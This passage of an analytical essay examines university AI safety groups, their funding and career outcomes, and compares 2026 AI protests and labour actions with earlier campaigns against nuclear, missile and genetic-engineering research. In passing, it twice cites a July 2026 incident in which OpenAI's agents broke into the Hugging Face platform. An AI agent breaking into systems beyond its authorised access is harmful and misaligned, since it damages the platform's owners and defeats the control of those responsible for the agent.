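Much of the support for groups now comes through Kairos, a nonprofit founded in mid-2024. Kairos (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving had committed $50 million to it over two years. Its Pathfinder programme funds groups and assigns their organisers more experienced mentors. The programme has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. Kairos also funds Chin and Rodskog's search for founders.

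University groups will receive only part of the $50 million. Kairos also runs workshops, SPAR, and a residency for people who want to manage projects rather than do research. It plans to add an incubator for new organisations and a database of job candidates. Its staff grew from three in January 2026 to 12 when it announced the grant, and it aimed to reach 18 by the end of the year. One reader of the announcement worried that Kairos was taking on too many new directions at once.

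### Georgia Tech's figures

The table covers the introductory courses run by Georgia Tech's organisers. They call 2025–26 an outlier year, so their results are probably better than a typical group's.

| Course | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted | Accepted in person / online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, technical | 150 | about 58 | 39% | 28 / 30 |
| Autumn, policy | 94 | about 22 | 23% | 5 / 17 |
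| Spring, technical | 88 | 68 | 77% | 50 / 18 |
| Spring, policy | 27 | 21 | 78% | 11 / 10 |

The group received 359 applications for its courses and filled about 169 places. A fifth of the applications came from non-students. The group accepted a larger share of applicants in spring because far fewer people applied.

About half the participants in the technical cohorts stayed to the end, compared with about 85 percent in the policy cohorts. If all 169 people accepted had started, roughly 100 would have finished. The organisers reported that some participants were extremely engaged, but many stopped attending or doing the reading. They are considering having participants do the reading during the sessions.

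More than 15 members won paid fellowships or full-time jobs. They went to places including METR, Meta's alignment team, the American Enterprise Institute think tank, and the Georgia House of Representatives. The organisers count fellowships and jobs together, so the number of people with lasting jobs could be well below 15. Dividing 15 by 169 to get a placement rate would also be misleading, because some of those placed may have joined in earlier years.

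The group had less success with people who had finished the introductory course but were not ready for a competitive fellowship. It sorted some of them into six research teams and expected only two of the teams to produce anything publishable. The participants blamed a lack of time. The organisers then asked others to pick SPAR mentors, propose follow-up work and try it for a week or two, but none continued the projects independently.

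The clearest failure was a series of technical training cohorts in which participants worked through a demanding curriculum and could ask for help. Only two of about 40 participants still work with the group. The others may have used what they learned elsewhere, but the organisers concluded that people need much more contact to finish such a course. They have replaced the cohorts with workshops of two or three hours, which they say achieve similar results for motivated people at much lower cost.

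### Where trainees end up

Kairos used an AI agent to search for past participants in its programmes who now had full-time AI safety jobs, and staff then checked each result. They found about 80 people at organisations they considered committed to AI safety, a count Kairos calls conservative. The total covers all Kairos programmes, so it is not an estimate of what university groups achieve.

Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* looks at a later career stage, using the profiles of 647 current and former participants in nine competitive fellowships, the largest of which was MATS. About 80 percent of the alumni seemed to be working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay calls the figure directional because he produced it quickly, partly with AI tools, and without a formal definition of working in AI safety.

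The figure is probably too high because Clay could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have stayed in the field have more reason to mention it. Clay did not study whether the 647 had belonged to university groups. Since these fellowships choose people who are already well prepared, their alumni should be much more likely to stay in the field than students who take an introductory course.

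### Would they have done it anyway?

None of these figures estimates the groups' counterfactual effect, because none comes with a comparison to similar people who did not take part. Georgia Tech's experience suggests that many of its successful members might have entered the field anyway. Its organisers write that almost everyone in the group who has completed a competitive fellowship, or seems likely to stay in AI safety, was interested in the subject early on. They therefore recommend concentrating on a few exceptional people. That may be a sensible use of their time, but exceptional and interested people are also the most likely to enter the field without help.

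News about AI is another explanation for the career changes, since people worried by it might well have changed careers without a course. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos reports that many applicants cite recent events, such as the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or the incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Kairos also estimates that its most promising participants now take about five to nine months to start making a difference, and attributes this speed mainly to a stronger sense of urgency.

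Several organisations can also count the same person in their totals. A student might take Georgia Tech's reading course, do a SPAR project and then join MATS. All three could reasonably list that student as a success, so adding up their figures would count one person three times.

Kairos thinks it was the main cause of a large fraction of its 80 careers. It says that it reaches people early, that many of them had not taken part in any other organisation's AI safety programmes, and that it surveys participants before and after. This is some evidence, since Kairos probably contributed to the career of anyone who had never heard of AI safety before joining one of its programmes. But someone who used only Kairos might have used another programme if Kairos had not existed. People are also poor judges of what they would otherwise have done, and Kairos has an interest in a favourable answer.

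Chin and Rodskog cite a 2023 survey in which people working on catastrophic risks named university groups more often than any other influence on their careers. The survey supports recruiting at universities in general. It is weaker evidence for AI safety groups, because most of them were then less than two years old and many respondents were presumably thinking of older groups on other subjects.

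A better test would compare people who narrowly got into a programme with people who narrowly missed out. Suppose a programme accepts 500 applicants and 60 of them later work in AI safety, as do 45 of the 500 rejected applicants who came closest to getting in. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the programme caused about 15 of the 60 careers. SPAR, which expected to accept well over 500 of its 6,000 applicants, is large enough for this comparison. Georgia Tech's numbers are small, but its organisers say that their selection is noisy and that they turned away several great applicants in the autumn for lack of space.

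Even this would not show how much the whole field gained. If a nonprofit has one vacancy and two good candidates, training a third may only change who gets the job. The gain is larger where employers cannot find suitable people. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the field's main shortage was no longer researchers but people who could run projects and organisations. If so, training one more researcher may now add less than it did a few years ago.

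University groups probably lead some students into AI safety careers, especially students who would not otherwise have met anyone in the field. One reader of Georgia Tech's account wrote that the group had played a substantial role in introducing them to AI safety, which they now work on full-time. But the existing data don't show whether a group causes most of its placements or very few.

### Results other than careers

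Georgia Tech's group has also had some influence on its university. Its organisers met about eight professors, and at least six professors have verbally agreed to contribute to an AI safety research centre. The dean of computing has told the group to go ahead with the centre. The meetings also led to a collaboration with Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, and to research on interpreting AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Most of this is at an early stage, and a joint project does not show that a company has changed how it builds or tests its models.

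The approach to professors differs from Stanford's in 2022, when Mukobi planned to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" to protect the group's reputation. His group instead taught a seminar for course credit, and about 100 students had completed its discussions on AI safety by July 2023. By then, Stanford's computer science department was planning a regular course on the subject, to be taught by a postdoctoral researcher. The group may have helped create demand for the course, but the department had other reasons to offer it, since ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and well-known AI researchers had begun to warn about the technology.

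Neither Georgia Tech's account nor Kairos's announcement credits a student group with a law, testimony to legislators, a university rule about AI research or a safety practice that a company adopted. The organisers wrote to advise other groups and recruit staff, so they may have left out smaller results, but they would have had good reason to mention a major one.

### Do the groups help AI companies move faster?

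According to the Anchorage Daily News, Open Philanthropy set out to build a pipeline of young people who would join top AI companies and press for change from within. Critics of this approach fear that university AI safety groups supply talent to the companies that train the most capable models, and so help them build dangerous systems sooner.

This could happen, for example, if people join a group to work on safety and end up making AI more capable. Clay estimated that about 4.5 percent of the fellowship alumni, or around 30 people, worked outside the safety teams at frontier AI companies. This suggests that most alumni do not end up in such jobs, though the figure is as rough as his others and does not cover students who left after a reading course. Some of the 30 might also have joined the same companies without a fellowship, in which case training them did no harm.

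The other possibility is that safety work itself speeds up the companies. A commenter on the Kairos announcement gave an example in which AI progress requires one safety researcher for every nine capabilities researchers, who make models more powerful. The example assumes that high salaries make capabilities researchers easy to find, so companies are short of safety researchers. Each new safety researcher would then let a company make use of nine more capabilities researchers, and training safety researchers would speed up AI progress even if they all stayed in safety.

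An organiser of a university group, who does not work for Kairos, replied that Kairos screens for applicants who care about making AI go well, helps them judge whether working at an AI company is a good idea, and supports people who go into policy and politics. The organiser added that safety is so much more neglected than capabilities that accidentally training one capabilities researcher for each safety researcher would probably still be worthwhile.

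For example, if 900 people work on capabilities and 100 on safety, adding one person to each raises the safety workforce by 1 percent and the capabilities workforce by only about 0.1 percent. This answers only the worry about people who change sides, and does not help if the companies need safety researchers in order to go faster, as the commenter said. He wanted a robust programme that encourages people to leave if they are making things worse, and doubted that the field had a good record of this.

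Clay's data cannot settle this second version of the objection, because his 4.5 percent leaves out the safety teams, whose work worried the commenter. The answer depends on how much a shortage of safety work slows companies down, and on what each person does there. A researcher who makes a model reliable enough to sell may well speed up its developer, while one who finds a flaw that delays a release slows it down. The organisers are right that the risk does not apply to all their placements, but they have not shown that the placements at AI companies do more good than harm.

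### The walkout of 20 October 2026

Other critics think AI safety groups worry about the wrong things. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, and other AI ethicists told the Anchorage Daily News that the movement draws attention away from existing harms, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending. The student protests of 2026 were often about such immediate problems. In May, ThePrint's *Northeastern, Columbia and more* (2026) described American students demanding that universities stop using AI in grading, lesson planning and graduation ceremonies.

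The largest coordinated protest was a national walkout on 20 October organised by Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and labour unions launched in August. According to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026), the protesters wanted a national freeze on AI development and more public participation in decisions about how companies develop AI and governments regulate it. Speakers in Boston planned to discuss jobs, democracy, the environment and public safety.

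*National Walkout to Freeze AI*, Irreplaceable's web page for the event, listed 22 partner organisations, including the nurses' union National Nurses United, the Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen and the climate group Sunrise Movement. It also quoted people at the AI companies, including Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, who had written in September that "ai might kill everyone and we need to slow down". Some of the protesters' best material therefore came from safety researchers inside the companies, whether or not those researchers supported the walkout.

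KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that activists held rallies in 50 cities and on college campuses. The reported crowds were small. About two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens at the State University of New York at Purchase. If those crowds were typical, total attendance was perhaps one to three thousand, but two crowds are too few for a reliable national estimate.

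The students at Purchase took part for various reasons. Ryan Dolinsky, who studies mathematics and computer science, worried that AI would replace coding and other entry-level jobs. Zoe Marks thought that students were losing the ability to read and write. Concerns like these could attract many people who have never thought about losing control of advanced AI, but they also require different remedies. A freeze on new models, for example, would not stop students from using existing ones to write essays.

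The walkout has not produced a freeze. In early September, before the walkout, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed temporarily pausing advanced AI development, so the walkout cannot have caused their bill. It may have helped keep the issue in the news before the November elections, but its organisers were competing for attention with the companies' warnings and many other stories about AI.

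University AI safety groups do not seem to have had a formal role in organising the walkout nationally. Judging by their names, none of the 22 partners is such a group. The organisers evidently did not depend on having a safety group on campus, since they planned walkouts at Northeastern, Johns Hopkins and Wellesley, which were all on Chin and Rodskog's July list of places without one. They also expected students from MIT and Harvard, which have had safety groups since at least 2023, and members of those groups may well have joined as individuals. Kairos reports that people in its programmes have become more involved in politics, for example by canvassing for candidates who care about AI safety.

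### The campaign against Cal State's OpenAI contract

Students in California had a more specific target, the California State University system's contract with OpenAI. The contract, announced in February 2025 and worth about $17 million, gives the system's students and staff ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for universities. WYSU's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) reported that the system awarded it without competitive bids.

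By March 2026, more than 1,600 faculty, students and alumni had signed a petition against renewing Cal State's ChatGPT Edu contract, according to *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). The petition, Action Network's *Cancel ChatGPT Edu. Invest in Humans*, argued that ChatGPT Edu was an ordinary chatbot with better privacy and security and was not designed for education. In late April, students protested on several campuses. At Chico State, they demanded that the university system let the contract expire (The Orion, *CSU-wide protest against OpenAI comes to Chico State*, 2026).

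The university renewed it anyway, for three years at $13 million a year. LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT* reports that the university can cancel each year with notice. Officials said that access to good AI tools was a matter of equity, and that an advisory committee and its three subcommittees had unanimously recommended renewal. The new contract covers 675,000 users, up from 500,000 the previous year, when the university paid $15 million. The annual price per user therefore fell from $30 to about $19. The protests might have helped the university bargain, but customers can usually get a lower price just by buying more.

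Protesters then tried to have the new contract cancelled. *'OpenAI is a scam'* (Vasek, 2026) reports that members of Students for Quality Education rallied at Chico State on 14 October as part of statewide demonstrations. On 20 October, the day of the national walkout, students at San Diego State protested at their student union. The $39 million contract was still in force, according to *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (Hyson, 2026). The contract can be cancelled each year, which gives the campaign another chance, but its best opportunity was probably before the renewal, when the university only had to let the old contract run out.

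The University of California, the state's other large university system, has since made a similar choice. In November it agreed, despite faculty objections, to a $1.2 million deal that gives all its students and faculty full access to ChatGPT Edu, according to LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026).

### The Warwick referendum

In November 2026, students at the University of Warwick in England voted to commit their students' union to lobbying for limits on the promotion and use of AI in teaching, assessment, governance and marketing. Evans and Deakin (2026), in *Students vote in favour of Ethical AI and disaffiliating from NUS*, reported 1,043 votes in favour, or more than 89 percent. The group Ethical AI Warwick led the campaign, and nobody organised against it.

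It was the campaigners' second attempt, after too few students voted in the summer. Turnout was still only about 4 percent, so the result is weak evidence of what most Warwick students think. Supporters mainly argued that unregulated AI undermines academic integrity, threatens the livelihoods of students and staff, and exploits students' intellectual property. The vote binds the union but does not require the university to change anything.

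## How far the older cases apply to AI

Governments paid for most of the technologies in the older cases, and universities or federal laboratories did much of the research. Companies now build the most capable AI models, mainly with money from investors and customers, so some of the methods that worked for earlier campaigns are no longer available. But AI campaigners have some advantages that the atomic scientists and biologists lacked, including allies inside the companies and much more money.

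### Who owns the laboratories, and who pays

In 1969 MIT's faculty could vote on missile research because MIT owned the laboratory that did it. No faculty has a vote at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Universities train many of these companies' researchers and buy their products, but neither gives students much control over the companies. Cal State, for example, pays OpenAI $13 million a year, while the company's revenue runs to tens of billions of dollars. The closest older case is the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), where most of the money went to laboratories that the scientists' pledge to refuse SDI funding barely reached.

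The NIH could set rules for recombinant DNA because it funded so much of the research. No agency has that position in frontier AI. The US government is an important customer and can also set conditions, but so far the Pentagon has used this power to remove restrictions. In 2026 it pressed AI companies to let the military use their models for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted these or similar terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and told defence contractors to stop using its products. A federal appeals court upheld the label in September, although a California court had found a parallel one unconstitutional, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

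Companies using their own money do nearly all the AI research that worries campaigners, so rules attached to grants would also miss most of it. Restraining these companies would take legislation, which is harder to win than a condition on a grant, as the failed bills on recombinant DNA showed.

### Project Maven and what followed

Google's military contracts are the best test of whether company staff can do what university scientists once did. In April 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone video. Nearly a dozen resigned, and more than 700 academics signed a letter supporting the employees, as The Intercept (2018) reported. By the start of June, Google had decided not to renew the contract. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) attributes the decision to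 the protest, which is consistent with the timing.

Google then published AI principles. It promised not to develop weapons, or surveillance technology that violated international norms, but said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and other matters.

The protest therefore changed one contract and Google's own rules, but it did not stop Maven. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that the contract, worth a few million dollars, expired in March 2019 and that Palantir, a data company, took over the work. Google removed the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, defended the new principles in a blog post that cited global competition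 for leadership in AI.

In April 2026 more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked the company to refuse classified military work. Google signed a classified deal within about a day of receiving their letter, and Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) confirms that researchers were protesting while the deal was being made. Under the contract, the Pentagon should not use the technology for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that Google could not enforce either limit.

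Several things had changed since 2018. A Google employee who had resigned over Maven said that layoffs had weakened the staff and that the company had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. Rival companies had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic also showed how much a company could lose by refusing, whereas in 2018 Google had given up only a small contract.

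Protest still had some effect elsewhere. OpenAI's Pentagon deal led to dissent among its staff, customer boycotts and at least one senior resignation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. This is good evidence that the backlash influenced OpenAI, but the company has published only part of the contract, so it is hard to tell how much the terms improved. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. Some of Google's 2018 policy may therefore have survived the removal of the pledge.

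### Refusal when AI does some of the research

Refusing to work on a technology has the most effect when the people who refuse are hard to replace. AI now writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research, and this automation can make refusal either less or more effective.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and AI learns to do 80 percent of their work. The company could then do the same research with 200 people, so losing 100 would not push it below its old pace. But if its rivals also use AI, it will need to move faster than before and will want all 1,000 people on the work that AI cannot do. Losing 100 would then reduce that work by a tenth. Researchers who refuse to work could therefore keep some leverage for a while, then lose it quickly once AI can do nearly everything.

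The refusals so far have come one at a time. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director left over the Pentagon contracts in June 2026. In October, Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on electricity grids, resigned for similar reasons. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with a wave of researchers who had quit because they feared that AI might turn against humanity. There is no sign that any of these departures delayed a model. The SDI pledge at least let thousands of scientists refuse together.

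Some DeepMind staff in Britain are trying to unionise. On 12 November two unions asked a government committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, which could cover about 1,000 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A union would make collective refusal easier, but when British law compels an employer to recognise one, it normally requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays, so winning the ballot would not give staff a say over military contracts.

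### The Asilomar AI principles and the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, copied the biologists' methods. In January 2017 it held an invitation-only conference at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The participants produced 23 voluntary principles on research, ethics and long-term risks. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it.

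The principles influenced later statements of AI ethics, but they were not binding. Hassabis signed them, including the principle that countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Eight years later he defended Google's removal of its weapons pledge. The principle required so little that this did not strictly break it.

No company is known to have paused because of the 2023 letter. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report (Vermeer, 2024), says that even many of the people who wrote and signed the letter ignored it. The letter did attract attention, which was part of its purpose according to Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and one of its organisers. President Biden issued an executive order on AI seven months later, but ChatGPT had already made AI a political issue, so the timing is weak evidence that the letter mattered.

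Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, make three criticisms of the institute's campaign:

- It promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority, and drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing.
- It gave the public almost no part in setting the agenda.
- It strengthened the control of an industry whose members had a financial interest in AI.

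The first criticism is weaker than it was in 2024, because incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 suggest that losing control of AI is not only a problem for future generations. The second is fair. The third applies more to the principles than to the letter, which asked companies to stop their most valuable work and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused.

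Blue and Hogan also quote a warning from Paul Berg, who led the 1974 moratorium. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists from publicly funded institutions should work with the public on regulation as early as possible, and that once corporate scientists dominated a field "it will simply be too late". After the moratorium, Biogen accepted rules in Cambridge, which suggests that companies can operate under restrictions, but the city government could enforce those rules.

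### Antitrust law

AI companies that wanted to pause together would face a legal problem that the biologists did not. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because it protected public safety. Companies therefore cannot assume that good intentions will protect them from a lawsuit.

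AI companies have raised the antitrust risk themselves. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, whereas OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Most of the experts who replied to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

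Antitrust law makes the 1974 model, in which the people doing the work agree to wait, much harder to copy. Any company can still slow down on its own, competitors can lobby together for a law, and Congress can order all of them to stop.

### Measuring the danger

Scientists in the fallout debate agreed on how to measure strontium-90 in milk and teeth, even though they disagreed about the harm it caused. There is no comparable measure for AI. Researchers can test whether a model can write malicious software or deceive its users, but these tests do not show how likely a catastrophe is.

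Vermeer considered this lack of agreement a serious weakness, because governments cooperated on nuclear weapons partly by imagining specific, well-understood disasters. He thought scenarios for an AI catastrophe lacked the same detail. The incidents of 2026 have made some dangers more concrete, but people can still disagree about what those incidents imply for more capable systems.

Independent evidence about AI is also harder to get. The volunteers in St. Louis could collect teeth without the AEC's permission. Outsiders can test AI models that are on sale, but they need a company's cooperation to examine a model before its release or to see how the company uses it internally. Even Google cannot see what the Pentagon does with Google's models on a classified network cut off from the internet, as The Next Web explains.

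Researchers can agree to stop without a shared measure, as biologists did in 1974 when they had no data on the accidents they feared. But those biologists were a small group whose members mostly shared a view of the risk, while AI researchers are numerous and disagree about it.

### The data-centre votes of November 2026

Local opposition to data centres is the closest AI parallel to the fights over missile sites in the suburbs and genetic engineering in Cambridge. CNBC counted 41 measures to restrict data centres on ballots in 10 US states on 3 November 2026, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) lists electricity bills,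 water use and air pollution among the opponents' reasons.

These votes probably did more to restrict the industry directly than the pause letter or the October walkout, because voters could control local construction, and a company cannot train a large model without buildings, chips and electricity. The votes are too recent to show whether they have slowed AI development, and builders can look for towns that want the tax revenue. A local vote does not always stop even the project it rejects. Goldman (2026) reported in *A Michigan farm town voted down plans for a giant OpenAI-Oracle data center* that construction began within weeks of the vote.

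Local opposition can also fade, as it did in the suburbs after President Nixon moved the missile sites. A company that paid for its own power plant and used less water could satisfy many of the people who voted in November and still train the same models.

### Which history applies

Writers on AI disagree about which past technologies it resembles. Vermeer compares four. The table's last column is not from Vermeer and applies the same questions to the most capable AI models.

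| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both military and civilian uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Falling over time | No | No | Yes, for the leading models |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Chips and data centres, but not copies of a model |

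Vermeer assesses genetic engineering as it stood at the time of the 1975 conference. He concludes that an international agency like the one for nuclear energy could suit AI if AI proves very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor. If dangerous AI becomes cheap, he prefers partnerships between governments and researchers, as in genetic engineering. He warns against relying on software controls, because US export restrictions on encryption hurt American companies while determined users got the technology anyway.

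Vermeer also argues that a moratorium on AI is unlikely to succeed until people agree on the risks. The agreement among the biologists of 1974 supports this. But he describes private companies as leading the development of both genetic engineering and AI. That description fits biotechnology after 1980 much better than the university laboratories of 1974, so it makes the two cases look more alike than they are.

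Issues in Science and Technology concludes instead that self-policing by experts is never enough. One of its examples is Leo Szilard's attempt in 1939 to persuade physicists to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Some journals eventually held papers back. Soviet physicists noticed the missing papers, took their absence as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed their own government harder. Another example is the lie detector. American courts largely kept its results out of trials, but by 1983 employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year. In both cases a group of experts restricted what it controlled, but the technology spread elsewhere.

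The essay therefore calls for oversight by people outside the profession and for regular reviews. Its general claim is a little too strong, because the 1974 moratorium worked for the seven months it was meant to last. But scientists would have to restrain AI for much longer and under much stronger commercial pressure.

Supporters of AI protests are more hopeful about public pressure, pointing out that campaigners have restrained technologies with rich and powerful backers. European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, and Germany closed its last nuclear power plants in 2023. In 2021 Harvard researchers postponed a balloon test in Sweden after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people. The test was part of a project on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. Supporters argue that if protesters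 could overcome corporate lobbying and national interest in those cases, AI development is not inevitable either.

Critics argue that the campaigns against nuclear power and genetically modified crops are misleading precedents, because governments see AI as far more important to national competition and its developers can spend much more on lobbying. Many of these critics also think the earlier campaigns did harm by restricting technologies that were safer or more useful than the alternatives. They would prefer to follow the example of CFCs, the ozone-damaging gases that governments phased out on scientific advice. They fear that public anger without such advice would restrict useful AI and leave the most dangerous systems alone.

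The supporters can partly answer this, because environmental groups and consumer boycotts also helped to restrict CFCs, so public pressure can work alongside scientific agreement. But their examples have another weakness. Earlier campaigns could influence institutions like Harvard, and European restrictions did not stop the United States from planting more than 70 million hectares of modified crops. A company can offer an AI model worldwide from any country that allows it, so restraint in one place would achieve even less than it did with crops.

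### Advantages that earlier campaigns lacked

University AI safety groups have closer ties to AI companies than the students of 1969 had to MIT's missile designers, because some former members work at the companies or at organisations that test their models. Information can travel quickly through these contacts. When Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned that AI could soon wipe out humanity, Laiba Rehman, a student on leave from the University of Leicester, helped organise an emergency protest, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*.

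Sympathetic insiders can also change some decisions. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits safety researchers with persuading companies to devote significant computing power to their research. Critics worry that this mainly improves the companies' image while they build more powerful models.

Google's Pentagon deal showed how little personal access can achieve on a question that matters to management. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, spent two months trying to prevent the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes a lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a legal brief in support of Anthropic. Turner also proposed a framework for such contracts, but nobody evaluated it, and Google signed the deal. Insiders may have more influence over safety testing than over military use, since the company can also benefit from finding faults early.

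Public concern is a second advantage. In 1985 most Americans thought a Star Wars system could work, so the physicists were arguing against public opinion. Transformer cites a survey in which 72 percent of the British public said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2023. This should help, but people can want regulation without wanting a pause, and those worried about jobs may support quite different laws from those worried about electricity bills or human extinction. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks a mass movement would end up promoting misguided proposals.

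The groups also have far more money than most of their predecessors. The atomic scientists' federation started in 1945 with a small office and one secretary, whereas Kairos alone has a commitment of $50 million over two years. Most of that money pays for training and support rather than lobbying, and the industry can easily match it. In August 2025 investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a network of political campaign groups that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI development and oppose those who do not.
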